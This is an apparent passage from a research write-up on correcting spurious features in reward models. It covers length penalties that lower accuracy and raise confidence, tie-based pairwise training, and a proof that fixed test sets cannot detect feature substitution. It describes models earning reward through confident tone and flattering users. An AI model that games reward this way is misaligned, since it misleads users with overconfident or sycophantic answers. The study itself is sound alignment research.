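The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the models became less accurate and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty had neither side effect. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that hedges take extra words and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a length penalty removes hedges first. Sycophancy, measured by how often a model abandons a right answer when the user objects, didn't change significantly.

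The experiment gives stronger evidence that the penalty harmed the model than that it made the model rely more on confidence to earn reward. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the added overconfidence comes from the drop in accuracy. The 95% range for accuracy at λ = 8 is also wide, from 29% to 52%. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether reliance on confidence increased, and that they used only one dataset, one reward model and one starting model.

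The log-linear formula shows how a substitution of this kind could also happen in pairwise training. In the two-feature example, ties that varied length moved weight from length to correctness because the two were correlated. If the second feature is a confident tone instead of correctness, and the other numbers stay the same, the same ties cut the weight on length from 0.08 to 0.025 and raise the weight on tone from 0.08 to 0.108. Ties reduce reliance only on features that differ within the tied pairs. Ties that also varied tone would hold down both weights, which is a reason to use ties that differ in many ways at once.

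Spurious features are often correlated with one another. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit users who had asked whether they were in the wrong. Other readers had judged these users to be at fault. After controlling for model and prompt, responses that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, so a penalty on length could favour flattery.

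They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can tell whether a correction has helped, even if the true quality of every response is known. Their proof uses a reward that adds up length, another spurious feature and quality. When the developer removes length from this reward, average quality changes by

−(correlation between length and quality in the starting model's responses) / β

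Quality falls if the model's longer responses tend to be better and rises if they tend to be worse. A fixed test set with responses from other sources doesn't contain the model's correlation between length and quality.

Their definition of substitution is broader than the name suggests, because it covers any change in another spurious feature when true quality doesn't improve. In the proof's example of harmful substitution, the other feature falls. The proof still shows that fixed test sets aren't enough, but a developer should check which way each feature moved before concluding that pressure has shifted to it.

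None of the 30 works in the survey reported enough to rule out substitution. Ruling it out requires measuring the quality of the model's answers before and after the correction, along with features that the correction didn't target, such as confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues show that this comparison also works for DPO, whether the developer changed the loss or the data, so it could test tie training directly. The main hotel and emoji results measure how well a model ranks pairs, so they don't establish whether a model trained with ties would write differently.
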